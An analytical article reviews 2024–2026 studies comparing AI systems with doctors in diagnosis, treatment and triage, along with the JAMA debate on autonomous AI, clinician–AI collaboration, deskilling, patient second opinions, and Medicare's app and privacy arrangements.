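In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with real patients, again at Beth Israel Deaconess. A hundred adults with urgent appointments at its primary care clinic had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and 98 of them then saw a clinician as planned. Most saw a doctor, though about one in eight had an appointment with a nurse practitioner. A physician watched every chat, ready to stop it, but never had to. The physician added something three times, once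 to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

Eight weeks later, three doctors read each patient's record to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses had included it for 90% of the patients, and its first choice had been correct for 56%. Other doctors then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were whose. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective.

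AMIE had only the chat, while the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, and the study team also sent them AMIE's transcript with its list of possible diagnoses. This difference makes AMIE's even result on diagnosis more impressive. It probably also explains some of the impractical plans, since more diagnoses stay possible and more tests are needed when the patient can't be examined. The clinicians weren't strictly working alone, and how they would have scored without the transcript is unknown. In 57% of 44 survey responses, clinicians who had seen it reported that the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did.

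Finding no significant difference among 98 patients doesn't establish that the AI and the doctors are equal, and the patients were easier than average in some respects. The researchers left out emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints, and everyone needed a computer. Halfway through, the researchers also switched to a slightly weaker Google model because it was faster.

In two of the chats, the patient wanted to discuss something other than the reason the clinic had recorded for the visit. One concern was about pregnancy and the other about mental health. An AI that read only the appointment record would have started from the wrong problem. The conversations brought out the right one, which helps answer the objection about written cases.

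However, AMIE's confidence rose as each conversation went on, whether or not the model was moving toward the correct diagnosis, so it was a poor guide to accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues point out that doctors' confidence is equally uninformative.

### Treatment decisions

The newest evidence from test cases points against the common view, expressed in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), that AI is very good at diagnosis but doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on 150 primary care cases and converted graders' verdicts to a scale from 0 to 100.

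| | Choice of tests | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus (Anthropic) | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Doctorina, a specialized clinical system | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini (Google) | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 |

All five systems scored above the physicians on both tasks, but the gap between the best and worst systems was almost as wide as the gap between the best system and the physicians. On initial treatment, Gemini scored less than two points above the physicians and nearly 24 below Opus. A patient who follows the advice to ask "AI" could end up using either system. The researchers describe the treatment scale as exploratory, and no patient received any of the treatments.

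One possible reason the results from the test cases and the Boston clinic differ is that a grader can give full marks for a thorough set of tests that a real patient couldn't afford or wouldn't turn up for. A doctor working in the clinic has to consider both problems. The difference may also arise because AMIE had only text information about its patients, or because it ran on Google's older Gemini 2.5 models, which Google has since replaced. Repeating the clinic study with a current model that has access to patients' records would help separate these explanations.

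### Where AI leads, and what nobody has tested

| Rung | Test | AI alone | Doctor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Six cases, GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 92% | 74% |
| Written cases, revealed on request | 304 NEJM cases, MAI-DxO (ICT&health) | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| Test cases | Initial treatment in primary care, Opus (*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*) | 86.6 of 100 | 61.2 of 100 |
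| Simulated patients | Medical histories rated favourable (Medical Economics) | 85% | 50% |
| Real records, revealed on request | 325 emergency admissions, MAI-DxO (ICT&health) | 80.3% | 46.8% |
| Real records | 79 emergency patients at triage, o1 (Brodeur and colleagues) | 65.8% | 54.4% and 48.1% |
| Live patients | 98 clinic patients, AMIE (Brodeur and colleagues) | No significant difference in diagnosis | More practical and cost-effective plans |

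AI's lead at diagnosis tends to shrink as the tests get closer to ordinary care. This may be partly because the two smallest gaps came from older models, o1 and Gemini 2.5. But when Microsoft tested one system on two sets of patients, its lead still fell from 47 percentage points on journal puzzles to 34 on emergency admissions. Generalists do relatively better with the kinds of patients they usually see.

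AI is clearly better than generalist doctors at naming a difficult diagnosis from text. It is probably also better at suggesting diagnoses from an emergency record, especially early on, when the record contains little information. The best models also do better at choosing tests and treatments on test cases. For live patients with everyday urgent complaints, AI and clinicians seem about equally good at diagnosis, but clinicians make more workable plans. Even on written cases, o1-preview and senior doctors listed similar shares of the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss, with no significant difference between them.

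These studies do not test Kennedy's comparison with "any doctor in the country." Their doctors were nearly all generalists, and none of the studies compared AI with a specialist working in their own field or with the team of doctors who would handle a difficult case. Nori and colleagues ask whether a system with such broad knowledge can be fairly compared with one physician, or should be compared with a whole hospital team. The comparison with one physician is the relevant one for patients who have only a family doctor, but these studies provide little evidence for patients already under a specialist's care.

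None of these studies measured whether patients fared better. A small 2023 randomized trial mentioned by Medical Economics comes closest. In it, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice program to adjust their insulin controlled their blood sugar better than patients under usual care. But the program followed dosing rules that a clinician had set, which is a much narrower task than choosing a treatment. Kim (2026), in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, reported on a Nairobi study of whether patients benefited from AI, but the clinicians in that study used it to check their own work.

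A more accurate diagnosis doesn't always improve a patient's health. Many of the complaints in the Boston clinic could clear up without treatment, so a more accurate diagnosis would have changed little for those patients. A correct diagnosis also doesn't help if the patient can't get the treatment, and extra tests can do harm. But correctly diagnosing a dangerous infection an hour earlier may save an emergency patient's life, and o1 had its largest lead at triage.

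An outcome trial of AI alone would require some patients to go without a doctor's judgement, which is hard to justify until safer studies have gone well. The lack of such trials is therefore not evidence that AI alone would do worse. Microsoft plans to have emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess talk to MAI-DxO directly and to compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. 字母榜 reported in late October 2026 that the partners had not yet published any clinical results.

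## Whether doctors improve or worsen AI's decisions

Physicians' organizations mostly want a doctor to use AI and make the final decision. This sounds better than AI or a doctor alone, since the doctor can accept the AI's good advice and reject the rest. The strongest published case against this position, which appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026, is that doctors tend to misjudge which advice to reject. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla, Abe Baker-Butler and Khosla's son Neal, concludes that AI alone will probably do better than a doctor with AI at the cognitive work of medicine, meaning finding things out and deciding what to do.

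### The argument of the *JAMA* paper

Put as a series of steps, the argument runs:

1. AI alone already matches or beats doctor alone at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.
2. AI is improving faster than doctors are.
3. Doctors who rely on AI may lose some of their own skill.
4. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctor alone, a doctor who steps in to correct the AI makes its decisions worse on average.
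5. So AI alone is likely to be better than a doctor, with or without AI.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives the evidence for the first step. On gathering information, it relies on Google's AMIE. In simulated exams, graders approved of 88% of AMIE's reviews of symptoms across the body, compared with 35% of the doctors' reviews. On diagnosis, the paper cites o3's large lead over internists on complex cases. On choosing tests, Microsoft's MAI-DxO beat the doctors on 56 difficult cases, at a 19.1% lower cost per case. On chronic disease, patients in the insulin trial who used the voice program reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care. On treatment, Emanuel and Baker-Butler have since put most weight on a study of 461 real visits, in a reply to critics that Wachter (2026) published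 in September in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*.

For the second step, the paper notes that most of the published comparisons left out reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. This is a fair point, and two more years of progress have strengthened it.

Emanuel and his co-authors say that AI now "rivals or outperforms" doctors at the five tasks, which allows for ties, but their claim about care is a forecast. Owens quotes them as saying that superior autonomous AI "will likely be ready" for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, quotes their closing sentence, in which they call better care from AI alone "in the near future" unsettling but probable. The title of Emanuel's 2026 follow-up article in the health news outlet STAT, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical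 tasks by 2030*, is firmer about the timing but limits the claim to some tasks.

The paper also acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated exams, and that a few recent studies found doctors equal to AI or better, for instance at diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. Robots also can't yet perform operations or deliver babies unaided. In an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), Emanuel said that AI systems are "inevitably going to make mistakes", and that nobody has settled when they are ready for use, how to pay for them or who is liable for their errors. He has high expectations of AI but criticized Kennedy's case for it.

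Three of the four authors have a financial interest in the subject. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI primary care company whose chief executive is Neal Khosla. Curai would gain directly if regulators stopped requiring a doctor's involvement. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the paper's main claim plausible, answers that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. That may be true, but it doesn't make these interests any smaller. They are a good reason to check the fourth step against the studies, because doctors with AI could still do best even if the first three steps are all true.

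### When a doctor's corrections help

Simple arithmetic can produce the apparent paradox in the fourth step. Suppose that AI gives the right answer for 90 patients out of 100 and that a doctor reviews every answer. If the doctor overrules one right answer in ten, nine patients lose a correct decision. To break even, the doctor has to fix nine of the AI's ten mistakes, which is difficult. If a weaker AI is right for only 60 patients, the same doctor overrules six right answers and has to fix only six of the 40 mistakes to break even.

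Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *r* the share of its right answers that the doctor replaces with wrong ones, and *c* the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects. The doctor with AI is then right in *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*c* of cases. This is more than *p* only when (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pr*, which means the doctor corrects more answers than they spoil. A doctor who corrects half of the AI's mistakes and spoils a tenth of its right answers improves any AI that is less than 83% accurate and worsens any AI more accurate than that. The same doctor can worsen a more accurate AI because it leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil.

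The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't. A doctor who overrules nine harmless recommendations and catches one fatal one lowers the score but probably helps the patients. The calculation also treats *r* and *c* as fixed, though both depend on how the software presents its advice and on what the doctor knows that the AI doesn't, such as that the widower's pill packets are unopened.

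The experimental evidence broadly fits the arithmetic. The paper's main support is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments with people and AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Where people did better than the AI, pairing the two improved the results. Where the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. But the meta-analysis also found that people with AI did better on average than people without it, so it supports giving doctors AI if they would otherwise work alone. The paper's other review, of 52 clinical studies, found only that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone, not that they did worse.

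The paper also compares medicine to chess, where computers playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers by 2017. But chess players and programs both have complete information about the board, while a patient's record is incomplete.

### Ignoring right advice

The best-known medical example is the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than doctors with their usual references. Doctors who could also consult GPT-4 scored only two points higher than those who couldn't. The scores don't show whether the doctors with GPT-4 read the right diagnosis and rejected it or never asked the question that would have produced it.

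Doctors using AI sometimes do almost as well as the AI alone. On the treatment cases that Brodeur and colleagues later used to test o1-preview, doctors with GPT-4 scored seven points higher than doctors without it, and only one point lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have come so close because the gap between unaided doctors and GPT-4 was small to begin with.

According to Medical Economics, the *JAMA* paper blames algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust software's advice even after learning that the software is more accurate. About three quarters of the studies on the subject have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, accepts that on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people using the same AI. But it says such tasks resemble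 licensing exams and don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

A reader's comment under Prasad's essay takes this objection further. Someone has already checked the facts in a written case, so a doctor who reviews the AI's answer can correct only its reasoning, which may be what the AI does best. In a clinic, the doctor would also check whether the facts are true. The comment cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their outputs. If that is typical of real records, studies on written cases underestimate what doctors add. Newer models may well make this mistake less often, but a doctor's copied-and-pasted error from ten years ago can look just like a fact to anyone who has only the record.

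The 461 visits answer part of this objection. In Zeltzer and colleagues' 2025 study of an online urgent care service, the AI questioned real patients by chat and recommended a diagnosis and treatment. A doctor then saw the patient by video, with the AI's recommendations available. Physicians who later reviewed the visits rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the doctors' final decisions optimal in 67%. Emanuel and Baker-Butler take this as proof that, outside the laboratory, AI alone can outperform a doctor with AI.

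The study is good evidence that the AI's advice was better than what the doctors did, but weaker evidence about how well doctors do with AI's help. The researchers couldn't tell whether the doctors had looked at the AI's recommendations, so some may have been working without its help. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI. The cases were common complaints, such as urinary and respiratory infections, for which following the guidelines is usually right.

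### Following wrong advice

Doctors who trust AI more will follow more of its advice, both good and bad. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted errors in AI suggestions. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers, and each worked through six written cases. Half the physicians had access to accurate suggestions for every case, while the other half had access to suggestions that contained errors in three of the six.

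In one case, a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood test showed antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and cited as evidence an electrical test of her muscles that the case did not include.

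The physicians given accurate advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. Because all the physicians took the course, the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

An earlier American study supports the same conclusion. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 states to assess written cases of acute respiratory failure with the help of a model that read chest X-rays. When the researchers gave the model a systematic bias, the clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline. Showing them which areas of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy, although regulators and developers often recommend such explanations as a safeguard.

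Both studies count against the assumption that a doctor's review makes AI safe, but they count against AI alone at least as much. A patient with no doctor would have received the planted wrong diagnoses in full, while the doctors in Lahore still earned most of the marks. The errors were also much more frequent than a good current model's would be. When errors are rare, people stop looking for them, and a trial with six cases cannot reproduce that effect. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) quotes a question from the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello about a doctor whose AI "was right the last 20 times" before something went wrong.

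### AI checks in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence that AI helps clinicians with live patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In 2024, Penda's first AI tool gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and Penda's reviewers found many cases in which clinicians hadn't acted on correct and useful advice.

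Penda then rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, to run automatically. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green mark means the model flags no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert warns of danger to the patient and blocks the screen until the clinician has read it, but the clinician still decides what to do.

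The timing of the check mattered. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to raise the threshold for red alerts, because clinicians start to ignore a system that interrupts too often. In the arithmetic above, these choices reduce the number of right answers that clinicians reject, without requiring them to become better doctors.

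The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics, some with the tool and some without. Independent physicians graded a random sample of 5,666 records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The effect grew after Penda started actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI and others for Penda. Better notes also don't always mean better care. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

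A randomized trial then covered nearly 10,000 patient encounters at 16 Penda clinics. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that six Kenyan family physicians again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool, which cost four cents a patient. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. After a yellow alert flagged the baby's fast heart rate, she listened to the heart and heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. The AI had only the heart rate from the notes, so neither it nor Njeri would have found the defect alone.

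The trial did not show that patients got better more often. NPR reports a statistically insignificant 23% decrease in treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms. In the raw counts in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026), failures were slightly more common with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). Statistical adjustment for differences between the groups could explain the discrepancy, and neither result rules out the possibility that the tool had no effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

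A similar caution applies to the *JAMA* paper. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects to it, drawing on the experience of quality improvement, a field that assesses care by its structure, processes and outcomes. Graders who mark a diagnosis or a plan are measuring process. In the Kenyan trial, process clearly improved, but outcomes did not measurably change.

The Kenyan studies support the physician groups' view that AI can be a useful tool for clinicians. But neither study included patients treated by AI alone, so they can't show that the clinicians improved on the AI. The benefit may also be smaller for fully trained doctors, who make fewer of the errors that the tool catches. Few American doctors use AI this way yet. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites an AMA survey in which 17% of physicians who use AI used it to help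 with diagnosis.

### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through relying on a tool that does the task for you. The main evidence in medicine is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the live video from inside the bowel. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

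The headline of Trang's (2025) STAT article on the study, "Doctors lose cancer-spotting skills when they use AI", is too strong. The study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, so those in the second may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did many more colonoscopies after adopting the software, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Still, all 19 doctors were experienced, and a fall of a fifth within months is worrying even if only half of it was due to the software.

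Penda's clinicians seem to have learned from their tool, AI Consult. During the first study, the share of visits in which their notes initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, so they were avoiding problems before the AI pointed them out, though they may partly have learned to write notes that satisfied the software. The colonoscopy software points at the growth while the doctor is still looking for it, whereas AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something down. A tool that lets people try first probably preserves more of their skill, but no study has compared the two designs.

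According to the *JAMA* paper, deskilling strengthens the case for using AI alone, because doctors who lose their skill will catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. But deskilling could equally be a reason for doctors to practise regularly without AI, as airline pilots do without autopilot. Which conclusion is better depends on how often the AI will be wrong or unavailable, and whether anyone else could step in.

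### The objections of Whyte and Wachter

John Whyte correctly complained in *Wired* that some of the paper's studies were simulations, which its authors had already acknowledged. This weakens the first step more than the fourth. Whyte told Owens that performing a diagnostic task isn't the practice of medicine, which is "an art", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Probably few would, but the paper limits its claim to cognitive tasks, and what patients would choose today doesn't establish what would serve them best. Whyte's position that AI belongs in a care plan governed by a physician assumes that the physician's involvement improves the plan. The paper disputes that assumption, and Whyte's published replies cite no studies to support it.

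Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, who has written a book on medical AI, made a more careful objection in his essay "On Straw Men and Doormen". He agreed that AI will often beat doctors when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors "may sometimes get in the way". But he doubted that AI could get those facts from patients, who usually don't know which of them matter. He cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when laypeople described a case to it than when it received the written version.

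One argument against replacing doctors with AI compares them to a hotel doorman who is replaced with an automatic door. The hotel then discovers that he did much more than open the door. Doctors, on this view, also do more for patients than diagnose and prescribe, and a hospital that replaces them will find out what it has lost when it is too late.

In their reply, Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the Oxford study "just a bad study". Its participants were describing someone else's case, so a person who read "worst headache" in the script might tell the AI about a "bad headache", a mistake the sufferer wouldn't make. They are right about that weakness, but real patients leave things out too, and the AMIE results they offer instead came from actors. The 461 visits are better evidence, at least for simple complaints. Wachter has since written that he expects AI to learn to extract the essentials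 of a messy case, so on this point they now disagree mostly about when AI will be able to do it.

They respond to the doorman analogy by saying that keeping a doorman does no harm, whereas doctors make deadly mistakes. They compare a doctor in the loop to a human driver with automatic safety features, who by their figures would still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars. But the case for driverless cars rests on results from real roads, and nobody has comparable counts of deaths and injuries for patients treated by AI alone.

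They also say that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year in the United States, and prescribe drugs unsuitable for older people to between 15% and 35% of those living outside institutions. Most of these doctors had no AI to check their work. A prescription for an unsuitable sedative is the kind of error that a red alert could catch, so the figures support the case for giving doctors AI as well as the case for replacing them.

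## AI as a second opinion for patients

When doctors consult AI, they judge its advice before a patient acts on it, but Kennedy was recommending that patients consult it themselves. A second opinion is more useful if it comes from an adviser independent of the first, because the two are then less likely to make the same mistake. Both advisers need the same facts, or a disagreement may mean only that one of them was missing something. The patient also needs a way to settle a disagreement, such as a test whose result would favour one diagnosis over the other.

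A specialist can usually provide all of this by reading the file, examining the patient again, having a pathologist recheck the biopsy, and ordering more tests. A chatbot with an uploaded record has most of the recorded facts but can't examine the patient. Its opinion is only partly independent because the record contains the first doctor's conclusions. It can suggest a test, but the patient then has to persuade a doctor to order it, often the one whose opinion is in question.

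### When the record contains the first opinion

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how much a doctor's reasoning sways a model. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 hard NEJM cases, first without help and then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. They still instructed the models to do their own analysis. The share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with an expert's list rose from 65.8% without the list to 93.5% with it.

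When the expert clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone, partly because they were repeating it. When the list left it out, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

When patients use a model for a second opinion, the loss matters more than the gain because it falls on those whose doctor missed the diagnosis. They most need an independent view, while a patient whose doctor is right gets little from a model that agrees.

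The models also repeated bad advice. Expert raters thought some of the clinicians' suggested next steps could lead to a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these, GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro on its highest setting 11.1%.

When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was uncertain, the models recovered the lost accuracy and still benefited from good advice. A patient could do the same, or describe the symptoms and test results first and upload the record only after getting an answer. Removing the doctor's conclusions from a long record is much harder, because they also appear in referral letters and prescriptions.

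None of this helps if the recorded facts are wrong. The widower's record wrongly lists him as taking his blood pressure pills, so a chatbot and a specialist who both rely on it will probably agree with his doctor. A second chatbot would be using the same false information.

### Medicare's plan for records and AI

The programme behind Kennedy's remarks is the Health Technology Ecosystem. It is run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency in charge of Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled Americans. CMS announced the plan in July 2025 with voluntary pledges from more than 60 companies and health organizations, according to KFF's *Charting the Way Forward* (2025). Participants agree to exchange records in standard formats, and patients connect to the network through apps. The first planned uses were diabetes and obesity management, digital replacements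 for paper forms at the doctor's office, and AI assistants that answer questions using the patient's record.

HHS adopted the same aim for the whole department in its December 2025 AI strategy. Fortune's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. turns to AI to make America healthy again* (2025) quotes the strategy's promise to give patients personalized guidance by "securely accessing and interpreting their medical records in real time".

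In February 2026, CMS announced a Medicare App Library, a directory of apps for people on Medicare. Developers must sign the data-sharing pledge and check users' identities, according to the American Hospital Association. Nine months after the programme's launch, Rock Health's *Policy 🤝 product* counted more than 700 organizations signed up and more than 120 products ready or nearly ready. By October the library listed only about two dozen commercial apps, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *AI, Tech Leaders Are Lobbying Trump Health Officials* (2026), a reprint of a KFF Health News investigation. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates health apps as medical devices, held a listening session on chatbots for patients in February to inform its future guidance.

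The plan therefore exists only on a small scale, and patients may be slow to take it up. Blue Button, an earlier Medicare service, began letting people share their data with outside apps in 2018, but fewer than 250,000 had used it by February 2022. Financial incentives may speed adoption this time. Landi (2026), in *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*, reports that CMS is rapidly expanding a ten-year scheme that pays digital health companies based on how their patients fare.

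To use one of the AI apps, a patient chooses it from the library, proves their identity, and allows it to connect to their Medicare information and health records. Medicare's guide, *Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) apps*, suggests asking the app what a test result means, which doctors are in the patient's network, or what to ask at an appointment. It warns that AI can make mistakes. It tells people to confirm medical decisions with their provider and to contact a doctor about new symptoms and treatment decisions.

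This is much more modest than letting patients "fact check their own medical advice", as Kennedy put it. The suggested questions are about understanding and preparing for care, and none is about whether the doctor is right. If the chatbot's answer conflicts with the doctor's advice, Medicare tells patients to settle it with a doctor.

### Which privacy law applies

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main American law on medical privacy, binds health plans, health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their data, and the contractors that handle patient information for them. It also binds CMS and so protects the records CMS holds, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Trump's HHS just embarked on a thorny journey in health IT*. HIPAA does not cover an app that a software company offers directly to consumers, as KFF points out. Test results that HIPAA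 protects at the hospital can therefore lose that protection when the patient uploads them to a chatbot. HIPAA would normally cover a chatbot that a hospital provides through a contractor.

Other laws cover part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for unfair or deceptive practices, such as breaking its own privacy policy. The Health Breach Notification Rule applies after a breach but doesn't require the safeguards that might prevent one. Some states, including California, give people the right to see and delete their data, but there was no federal equivalent when KFF published its brief in August 2025. CMS requires audits of access to data within its networks, but not after the data leave them.

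The app's privacy policy is therefore the most important document for a patient to read. The FTC can hold a company to its policy, but a policy that lets the company use records for advertising gives less protection than one that forbids it. Companies can also adopt the CARIN Code of Conduct, which sets expectations for how apps handle consumers' health data. *What CMS's Medicare App Library Means for Patient Access, Transparency, and Trust* (Wickenhauser, 2026) recommends the code as a source of consistency, though Wickenhauser is an executive of DirectTrust, which accredits companies under it. Patients can stop sharing Medicare data with an app at any time, but that doesn't by itself delete what the company already holds.

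### Members of the public with a chatbot

The best study of whether a chatbot's medical knowledge helps ordinary people is the Oxford experiment that Wachter cited against Emanuel. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and acted as though they were the patient. They named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

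The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the plausible conditions.

When given the full text, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

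Information was lost at two points. People often left out important details, and the chatbots named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. People then failed to pick out the right suggestions, so their final answers included a relevant condition only about a third of the time. The chatbots offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

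An uploaded record should reduce the first loss, because the patient no longer has to remember every symptom and test result. It helps much less with the second, because when a chatbot lists three possible diagnoses, the patient still has to decide which to take seriously. The study suggests that most people are bad at this.

The answers were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got correct advice to seek emergency care.

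Besides having people describe someone else's illness, which Emanuel and Baker-Butler criticized, the experiment is limited by its age. It ran from August to October 2024, with models that are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues accepted that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. AMIE's results with real patients in the Boston clinic give some reason for optimism, and suggest that some of the failure in the Oxford study came from chatbots that didn't ask enough questions.

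Both studies tested how well AI does with a new complaint. Someone who wants a second opinion already has a diagnosis and usually some test results. That information should make the conversation easier, but it also exposes the model to any mistakes the first doctor made.

### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, in January 2026. Days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it would send people to the emergency department when they needed to go. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and gender or whether a relative played down the symptoms. In each of its 960 responses, the model had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor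 within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

ChatGPT recommended too little urgency in 52% of its responses to emergencies, and it unnecessarily recommended seeing a doctor in about 65% of its responses to non-urgent cases. DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) describes a patient with symptoms of early respiratory failure. ChatGPT's explanation described the danger, but it still recommended waiting.

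The 52% figure comes from only four clear emergency cases, by one reviewer's count in the study's published *Peer Review File*. The reviewer noted that they covered only asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each case had 16 versions, which made 64 responses, and about 33 of those were wrong. The researchers then tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection in another 128 responses, and the model did well. If it had got all 128 right, the combined failure rate would have been 17%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model would miss a real emergency, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it.

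*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes another criticism, that the prompts required a single-letter answer and barred the model from asking questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had told their reviewers that their cases were complete and well organized, so real users would probably get worse results. They are probably right that missing information makes the task harder, but that doesn't answer the objection, since the chatbot can ask real users for what is missing.

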